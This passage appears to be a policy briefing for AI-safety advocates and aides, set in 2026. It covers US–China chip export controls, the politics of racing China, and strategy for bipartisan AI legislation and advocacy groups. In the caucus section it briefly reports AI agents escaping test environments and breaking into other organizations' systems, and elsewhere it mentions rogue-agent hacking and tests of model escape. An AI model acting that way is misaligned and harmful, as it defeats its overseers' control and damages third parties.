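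3. Nvidia certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for these or comparable chips, and doesn't expect the sale to cause one in the next 12 months.
4. Nvidia also certifies that it isn't offering Alibaba a better price or better terms than Americans get.
5. If Nvidia can't certify all of this, the Commerce Department must deny the export license.

The backlog test was the strictest part. A backlog meant a documented American order that Nvidia couldn't fill within normal delivery times, so during a shortage a single late order could have blocked the sale. If Nvidia had chips to spare, the bill would have added little more than a few weeks of paperwork. Supporters wanted to ensure that American companies had enough chips, but OpenAI's Sam Altman and others said they already did.

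The bill also allowed large American cloud companies that qualified as "trusted" to send chips to their own data centers in most other countries without the usual license, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States.

The text of Senator Jim Banks's AI chip legislation doesn't mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. His office promoted it in *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025) with the line that it "helps America beat China." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, used similar language. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* compared advanced chips to a jet engine for the American AI industry.

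Opponents appealed to the same goal. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the bill would weaken the worldwide market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, which Trump had scrapped. That comparison was likely to bother Republicans, although the bill gave Americans priority only over buyers from countries of concern. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others.

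The Senate passed its version of the annual defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on October 9, 2025, but the House version left the act out. White House officials urged Congress to drop it, and the final defense bill that Trump signed in December did not include it. The separate Senate bill for the GAIN AI Act went to the Banking Committee, and congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* shows no progress since the day Banks introduced it. That bill will expire with this Congress on January 3. Warren is likely to chair the committee in the next Congress, so a new version should at least get a hearing, but Trump could still veto it.

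### Chip exports in late 2026

The same month Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from an older generation, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States first, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

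Then Beijing restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia would have had to offer them to American buyers first. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

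Jensen Huang, who was out as Nvidia's chief executive for part of November, had long defended these sales as a way to compete. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." Beijing's restrictions suggest that its officials also think buying American chips makes China dependent. But the restrictions suggest that China will try to end that dependence no matter how many chips Washington lets it buy.

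On November 16 the administration announced new limits on renting computing power. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips had been using them through data centers in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify who is using their chips (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licenses. The rule took effect immediately, but companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get a license (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

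The administration is itself divided over how to compete with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said "I understand both sides of it." Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security usually writes export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the remote-access rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

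For now, China can't buy the most advanced American chips, Nvidia isn't shipping the H200s it is licensed to sell there, and it has become harder for China to rent either kind abroad. Many lawmakers want to go further. The House has passed a bill by Rep. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access to chips, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China.

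### Whether racing makes the country safer

Abiri criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing any risk. He argues that this belief makes sense only if three things are all true.

For the argument from competition to work, the American lead must last. Abiri shows how quickly it shrank on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and far more private investment. Ideas spread through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs, and falling costs let rivals catch up with less money.

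The competition argument also assumes that rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often speed them up by settling who is liable for harm, because companies and investors hesitate when they don't know. He compares AI rules to environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

Finally, the argument holds only if arriving first with few safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects this approach to make disinformation and hacking easier at first, then to help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually to push governments into deploying systems they can't control. If both countries drop safeguards to keep up with each other, both become more exposed to these risks.

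Abiri's evidence about the American lead is weaker than it looks. By the end of 2024, models were scoring close to the maximum on some of the tests he cites, so the gap would have shrunk even if American models were still much better at harder work. His figures are also nearly two years old. SAN reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best American models on some tasks but trailed them overall. The environmental comparison is also limited evidence, since a rule that helps an industry over twenty years can still cause a six-month delay that matters to a company.

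People who think an American lead is necessary for safety can accept a good deal of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. His company gains from being ahead, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. A developer with a year's lead has time to find a problem and fix it, while one with a rival a week behind will be tempted to skip careful testing. American law can't make a Chinese company test carefully, so if China were ahead, Americans would have to rely on Beijing's rules. To be useful, a lead would only need to last through the most dangerous period. Abiri concedes that one decisive year might justify the sacrifice.

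Staying ahead of China is a good argument for limiting chip sales and guarding models from theft, because both can lengthen the American lead without removing any safeguards. It is a poor argument for deregulation, since the lead makes people safer only if companies use some of that time for safety work. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and must let the government test each model for 30 days before release. If its researchers keep working on the next model during the tests, its released products stay about five months ahead. The tests would use up the whole lead only if all work stopped during each test for six releases.

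Critics of the race don't agree on how strong China is. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's abilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many American politicians wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States can slow down without losing because China is weaker than people fear. Abiri argues that racing isn't worthwhile because China catches up too quickly. If an advocate puts both arguments in one memo, an aide is likely to notice the contradiction.

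Abiri teaches law at Peking University. That is no reason to doubt his figures, but staff in a Republican office may ask about it, so anyone citing him there should bring it up first.

### The objection from family conservatives

Some conservatives reject the argument because of what Americans would have to give up. Michael Toscano, who works on technology at the Institute for Family Studies, told the 2025 National Conservatism Conference that the government's case for faster AI was essentially about beating China and growing the economy. He said the government was telling families to "part ways with everything" for the race, even the hope that their children would live happier lives.

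Like Toscano, most of the conference's speakers distrusted the technology industry, and the prospect of China dominating AI didn't change their minds. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said he didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the country when he wasn't sure how dedicated they were to it. Toscano even suggested working with labor unions, which conservatives have rarely treated as allies.

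A supporter of the race could reply that families would be worse off if an authoritarian government controlled the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious reply for military AI or the largest models. It is much less convincing for chatbots that form relationships with children, because limiting them would do little to help China. An advocate meeting a family-policy group should separate these chatbots from military AI and the largest models, and say that competition is no reason to leave children unprotected. Toscano's objection also doesn't apply to chip limits, which place very little burden on American families.

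### The case for a deal

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that the United States should keep competing with China while making an agreement with it on the worst dangers of AI. They think export controls have slowed China but can't stop it from eventually building very powerful AI. Both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a new pathogen, or if people lost control of an advanced system. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety or move sooner against Taiwan.

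The most original part is Brundage and Werner's explanation of why Trump could make such a deal. He said in his inaugural address that he wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker, and he prefers deals built on shared interests to alliances built on shared values. That preference could make it easier to agree on one danger without first settling arguments about human rights or the environment. He also seemed aware of the danger, since he had said AI might be "the rabbit that gets away." Brundage and Werner add that leading on safety could make American products more attractive abroad. A Republican aide could make nearly all of these arguments without criticizing the president.

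They are less convincing on how either country would know that the other was keeping its word. They suggest tracking the use of computing power and point to a Cold War project in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways to verify nuclear treaties. But AI developers can keep making their models more efficient, so the same amount of computing power can do more each year. Supporters of export controls could also fear that the White House will relax the controls to keep talks friendly, and Trump's remark about Lutnick gives some reason for that fear.

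### What the Trump–Xi talks changed

By November 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

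Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China called for more coordination and for AI to remain "always under human control." After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this commitment would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

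Thorbecke, an opinion columnist, thinks recent changes at Chinese companies matter more than the summit. Only 3.6 percent of the 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a published safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has hired another organization to check whether one of its models could escape human control. China's government added loss of control to its AI safety framework in September. A few weeks of changes don't prove that Chinese companies will accept burdensome limits, but an advocate can no longer tell an office that nobody in China takes the problem seriously.

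The talks make it riskier to argue only from rivalry. An office close to Trump may not want a memo calling any agreement with Beijing naive while the president is seeking one. Offices that distrust Beijing may still welcome it, particularly because the administration tightened its chip rules three days before the summit. The safest argument holds whether the talks succeed or fail. For chip limits, an advocate could write, "These controls give the president something to bargain with if the talks go well, and keep the chips out of China if they fail." An advocate who has called for permanent controls because China can never be trusted will have trouble explaining what the president should offer in return for a good agreement.

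### When to use the argument

Before arguing from competition with China, an advocate should ask what the policy would make harder for China to do. The argument fits limits on chip sales, which would make it harder for China to train large models, and better security at AI companies, which would make it harder to steal models. It also fits having CAISI test Chinese models for backdoors, which would make it harder for China to spy on American businesses.

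The China argument works poorly for policies that mainly restrict American companies. If an advocate introduces a testing bill by talking about the race with China, people will naturally ask why American models should have to wait. It's better to start with the hackers or accidents that the tests might catch, and to have the calculations about a six-month lead ready in case someone asks. For child safety or job losses, China is usually a distraction. The argument is even less suited to defending an agreement with Beijing, because someone convinced that every gain for China is a loss for America will see no reason to sign one.

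Other people may also be using China to win an argument about something else. One warning sign is that their conclusion stays the same whatever China does. For example, a company may say that state laws must go because China is catching up, but would still oppose those laws if China fell behind. Another sign is that a speaker cites the race with China to oppose safety rules but also wants to sell China advanced chips. A speaker can honestly hold both positions, as Huang's theory of dependence shows, but should be able to explain why.

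A proposal much broader than the threat it addresses also deserves suspicion. In July 2026 the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese AI models in the United States, where many companies use them because they are cheap. David Sacks said the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to remove competition. That accusation would be more believable if the government banned every Chinese model, and it would be hard to use against a rule that covered models with documented security flaws.

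Advocates should also watch how offices use their words. If an office later quotes an advocate's memo about the race with China to explain a vote against safety testing, the advocate probably gave a reason to stay ahead without saying what the lead was for. The next version could read, "We should keep our lead over China, and use some of it to make sure our own models are safe."

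## Winning sponsors from both parties for an AI bill

Senators can block most bills unless 60 of them vote to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The new Congress will have enough Democrats that sponsors will need few Republican votes to pass a bill, but many more to override a veto.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in January 2027 | 56 | 260 |
| Republicans needed to pass a bill | 4 | 0 |
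| Republicans needed to override a veto | 11 | 30 |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. If six Senate Democrats rejected a bill because it overrode state laws, its sponsors would need ten Republicans even with Trump's support. The margin is wider in the House, where 42 Democrats could vote no and the bill would still get the 218 votes it needs.

If Trump will sign a bill, its sponsors therefore don't need to find another seven Republican senators and 30 House Republicans. They could realistically find four Republican senators for a modest AI bill, but finding eleven would be very hard for anything Trump actively opposed.

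### Choose a narrow harm

The Take It Down Act is the clearest success so far. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the bill in the Senate, which passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025. The House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

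The act had advantages that most AI bills lack. Teenage victims could describe what had happened to them, and almost nobody defends the people who make such images. Melania Trump campaigned for it, so members knew the White House position before they voted. It also imposed duties on websites and people who post images, so AI developers had little reason to fight it. Digital-rights groups warned that websites would delete lawful posts to meet the deadline, but few members wanted to vote against a bill meant to help victims.

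Even a narrow bill can stall. A bill from Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but a June tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) showed no House vote.

Catastrophic risk is harder to narrow down, because the worst cases haven't happened. The most developed attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026 with two more members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing such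 risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it was a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Its main requirements include independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Dropping the other subjects gives fewer committees jurisdiction over the bill and fewer lobbyists a reason to oppose it.

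Narrowing a bill can also remove what an advocate cares about most. In September Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats," which leaves out loss of control. Before drafting, an aide should write down the one provision the bill must keep to be worth passing, because it is much easier to defend that provision early than to restore it later.

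### Find a lead sponsor in each party

A lead sponsor has to recruit colleagues and defend the bill to party leaders, so it helps if the sponsor has their own reason to want it. Aides should generally start with a member of the party whose votes are harder to get, which for most safety bills is the Republicans, and let that member change the draft before anyone else commits. Inviting the member to write a section, such as the one on reporting incidents, is better than only asking them to sign on.

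The best place to look for House Republicans is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on November 19, 2026. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Its co-chairs are Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. They started it after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members after such incidents, which should help members who don't sit on the relevant committees.

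Seven is far fewer than the 30 needed to override a veto, and joining a caucus doesn't commit anyone to vote for a bill. But these seven joined two months after Trump had called the danger a hoax, so they have shown some willingness to differ from the president. Moran has gone further, sponsoring a bill with Democrat Ted Lieu to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI models. A Republican more worried about small companies might prefer the separate Innovators Caucus that Reps. Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam are founding, which also wants to work on a federal framework.

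Both lead sponsors usually have to give something up. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the Obernolte–Trahan draft a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it." Obernolte had supported blocking state AI laws in 2025 with almost nothing in their place, but he accepted substantial federal rules in the draft. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, accepted limits on the states and drew criticism from her own side. An aide whose boss hasn't had to give up anything may want to check that the other sponsor's office has read the text closely.

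A committed sponsor from each party is not enough to get a bill to a vote. The Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess dangers including loss of control. In a September letter obtained by Solender, the two senators asked Senate leaders for a vote and wrote that recent hacking by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents can do. But Majority Leader John Thune, who decides which bills reach the Senate floor, was busy with his own AI bill.

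### Settle preemption early

Disagreement over state laws has hurt AI bills more than any other issue. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) argues that a pause on state laws would avoid fifty different sets of rules and give Congress time to write a national law. Opponents reply that Congress may never use the time. Some opponents are conservatives, such as Texas state senator Angela Paxton, who told The Texas Tribune (2025) that preemption was "federal overreach" and would stop Texas from enforcing its protections against AI-generated child pornography.

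People often misread the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025, the most famous defeat for preemption, by overlooking its connection to federal funding. The House's ten-year moratorium was part of a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority if its provisions affect federal money. To meet that condition, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants. Opponents warned that states that kept regulating could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband funding, far more than the $500 million set aside for AI, according to Axios (2025).

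Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz that exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses. But states would have had to show that those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to a second Axios report (2025). Critics said this put Tennessee's protections for children and artists at risk. Blackburn withdrew within about a day and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell's effort to remove the moratorium.

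By then, at least four Republicans, including Blackburn, publicly opposed the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Republicans had 53 senators, so if every Democrat voted against the moratorium, Cruz could lose at most three Republicans and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Once the outcome was clear, every senator except Thom Tillis voted to remove the moratorium, including Cruz, who had proposed it. The vote shows that the moratorium had become impossible to defend, but not that 99 senators support state AI laws.

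Republican leaders again tried and failed to pass AI preemption in late 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. All of them opposed preemption without a strong federal standard, but they would probably disagree on what that standard should be, so the coalition is much better at stopping bills than at passing them.

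The offers since then have been shorter or have given more in return.

| Offer | How long | State laws that would survive | In return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | 10 years | Few laws aimed at AI | Nothing comparable |
| Blackburn–Cruz, 2025 | 5 years | Some laws on children and likenesses | Nothing comparable |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on the use or deployment of AI | Federal safety rules for large developers |
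| White House–Blackburn talks, June 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | White House support for child-safety bills and a bill on digital replicas |

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In a document, Trahan's office listed laws that would be affected, including a California rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a floor for state protections into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the draft for the same reason as Carson. LawAI would keep the basic exchange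 of preemption for federal powers, but narrow the preemption and strengthen the powers.

An aide should settle four questions with both lead sponsors before anyone drafts the rest of the bill: which state laws it would preempt, for how long, who would enforce the federal rule, and what happens when the preemption expires. Listing the affected laws by name, as Trahan's office did, is better than using a general phrase. Opponents can use the list to choose targets, but without it they would compile a longer one themselves.

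### Line up the committee chair

Bills normally need a committee vote, and Cruz has shown how much the chair's support matters. In late 2024, shortly before he became chair of Senate Commerce, he and a few other Republicans kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation, including one that would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The bills had industry backing and sponsors in both parties, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach, according to Axios (2024).

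In 2026 Cruz himself took part in the negotiations, with Klobuchar and Thune. With the majority leader, the chair and a prominent Democrat behind it, the bill should have had an excellent chance. On July 30 Klobuchar promised to move it "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). On September 10, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had alarmed Congress, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

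The negotiators were considering a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask companies for proof that they were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

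By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That claim comes from unnamed sources, and a company's objections matter only if some senators share them. The simplest explanation is that Cruz wanted a bill about a few extreme dangers, and many Democrats thought such a bill was too weak to justify overriding the states.

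Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, was outside the talks. She wants independent testing and opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Leaving her out may have made it easier for Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune to agree on a text, but she is now the likely next chair. If their bill doesn't pass by January 3, they will need her consent to get a committee vote. They should ask her staff now which tests would be strong enough for her to accept some preemption.

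Lieu and fellow Democrat Bill Foster want a House select committee on AI with subpoena power, and Hakeem Jeffries is reportedly open to it, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Members of the committees that already handle AI may resist giving up jurisdiction. Unless the House gives the new committee power to send bills to the floor, sponsors will still need support from the chairs of the existing committees.

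### Learn the White House position

Trump's public statements in autumn 2026 are a poor guide to what he would sign. On September 13 he blamed warnings about AI on "a lot of negative forces" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

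The tone changed a good deal in those two months, but the policy changed less. All of these statements are compatible with voluntary testing, and none supports mandatory rules. The September statements did have an effect. Members had more reason than usual to act because the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Solender points out that Congress passed its last big bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, in the years after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. In September 2026 the president told Republicans there was no crisis, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned no AI votes before the House left for a six-week recess.

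The White House is also divided. During its June talks with Blackburn, factions disagreed about how many state laws a deal should override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). A friendly call from one adviser may therefore be weak evidence of White House support. The privacy association IAPP reported that Cruz would probably want the administration's approval before putting a package of AI bills to a committee vote, so uncertainty at the White House can stop a bill in committee.

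A sponsor's office should send the White House legislative affairs staff a specific text and ask which sections would lead to a veto. "Would he sign this if the audits were voluntary for the first year?" is more likely to get a useful answer than "Would the president support AI safety legislation?" When a bill nears a floor vote, the White House often publishes a formal statement of its position, which is a better guide than a social media post. Republican cosponsors should make the first approach, because the White House may not return a Democratic chief of staff's call.

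### Why popular ideas have not become votes

Polls find support for AI rules in both parties. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on a survey in which voters of both parties strongly backed a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers (Baeza Garcia, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, 2026). Respondents in both parties also supported rules when Gallup asked whether they would accept slower AI development, and when University of Maryland researchers mentioned that rules could harm innovation.

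Members of Congress have good reasons to discount the poll numbers that sponsors like to quote in meetings. None of these questions described a whole bill, with its preemption clause, penalties and effect on companies in the member's state. A voter who wants testing may also want to keep the state's own law, and a member has to vote on both at once. The polls also don't measure whether anyone would vote against a member over the issue.

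AI now appears to matter in elections. The new caucus's press release cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43 percent trusted neither party to manage it. Neither party can therefore expect much credit for a law they pass together, which may be one reason party leaders have been slow to spend time on one. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on September 15, during the public alarm.

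One poll result from the member's own state is more useful in a meeting than five national polls. The aide should bring the exact question wording and say who paid for the survey, because the member's staff will ask. The best question to commission would describe the bill itself, including its effect on state laws, and give the main argument on each side.

### The case for acting with one party

Some people think an AI bill doesn't need sponsors from both parties. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, and it survived years of Republican attempts to repeal it. Republicans passed their 2017 tax cuts without Democratic votes and made most of them permanent in 2025. Waiting for the other party can also mean passing nothing. The AI bills that Cruz and others held up in 2024 had sponsors in both parties, but they expired when that Congress ended. If AI is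 as dangerous as many of these sponsors believe, a two-year delay could do more harm than a partisan law.

Those laws lasted partly because millions of people noticed what they would lose. A rule on testing AI models doesn't send anyone a monthly check, so a later majority could repeal it without much protest. Democrats also passed clean-energy tax credits alone in 2022, and Republicans cut many of them three years later, even though companies had already built factories to use them. A partisan AI law would probably fare more like the tax credits than like health insurance.

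Neither party can pass a federal AI law alone before January 2029. Democrats lack 60 senators, and even a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, would face Trump's veto. Republicans had the presidency and both chambers in 2025 and still couldn't pass preemption. For now, a party acting alone can pass AI laws only in the states. California's Democratic government recently enacted two laws that set up independent assessment of new AI models and a registry of AI auditors, and Congress could override both. Democrats therefore have a reason to be choosy about a federal compromise, because a weak one could leave them with less than they already have.

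Basu thinks agreement on federal AI regulation is almost unimaginable before early 2029. Londono sees a chance to pass light rules that Trump could accept. Sponsors can prepare for either outcome by writing the bill they would pass in 2029 and, in 2027, offering the two or three provisions from it that four Republican senators and the White House might accept. If no Republican senator has signed on by the August recess, the sponsors should stop weakening the text and use the remaining time on hearings and evidence for the full bill. If Republicans win in 2028, the sponsors can offer the smaller version again.

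## Outside groups: one for both parties, or one for each

Sponsors of AI bills rely on advocacy groups to brief offices, organize voters and run advertisements. Founders can open one group to both parties or set up a separate group for each, with arguments that appeal to that party. In a single group, the same staff can take a proposal to both Republican and Democratic offices, but members have to work alongside people their own side distrusts. Separate groups avoid this problem, although opponents will look for a shared donor behind them and sometimes find one.

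### Humans First

Humans First tried both arrangements in the spring of 2026. The idea for the group came partly from Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's War Room podcast and wanted to unite Trump supporters and disaffected liberals against Silicon Valley's plans for AI. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen discussed the idea in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization that became Humans First, and the Center for AI Safety lent it money to get started.

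Humans First called itself nonpartisan. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led its left wing, and its right wing was led by Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In March, dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall to hear from both sides. Allen spoke for Trump's supporters, and one of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump.

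The experiment ended a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Humans First became a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. She told the Examiner that the left and the right worked in completely different ways and that even "our lexicon is different." She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust those they work with, and that her supporters and McCoy's disagreed about Trump.

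In Transformer's view, criticism of the group's ties to effective altruism also played a significant part. The two explanations could both be true, since conservatives who heard that criticism would have had more reason to distrust the other wing. The wings had also been fairly separate from the start. In Florida, for example, the group backed Gov. Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, and its state director was vice chairman of a county Republican Party, according to Spitfire News.

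The left wing was supposed to become its own organization, but by late summer that process was unfinished and McCoy had left. Allen left too, because he didn't want to belong to either side. Kremer's half added six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns or his first administration.

#### The May letter

On May 18, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Kremer, asked the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before release. More than 30 of the signers were pastors, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). In the excerpts in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), the signers tailored their appeal to Trump by praising his leadership, complaining of "unelected elites," and naming bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure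 as the dangers.

The signers' demand was stricter than most Democratic bills, but Trump's order two weeks later kept testing voluntary. Still, the signers showed that a Republican could call for government approval of AI models without using the left's language.

#### Whether it was a front

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement, built by effective altruists to persuade conservatives to support regulation. It pointed out that the group's website did not name Zhang or Agarwal, and that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It also predicted that institutions without conservatives would write the safety rules and use them to censor AI models. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* added that Humans First used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes.

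Kremer answered that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Examiner. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children.

The critics are right about who started the group. Kremer has also confirmed that it still owes the Center for AI Safety the start-up loan, but she wouldn't give the amount. So Moskovitz's money may have helped indirectly, even if her statement is literally true. But the censorship charge doesn't fit the May letter well, since the dangers Axios quotes from it have nothing to do with speech. A group's members can also have different motives from its founders. Even The Dossier says Bannon's doubts about AI might be genuine.

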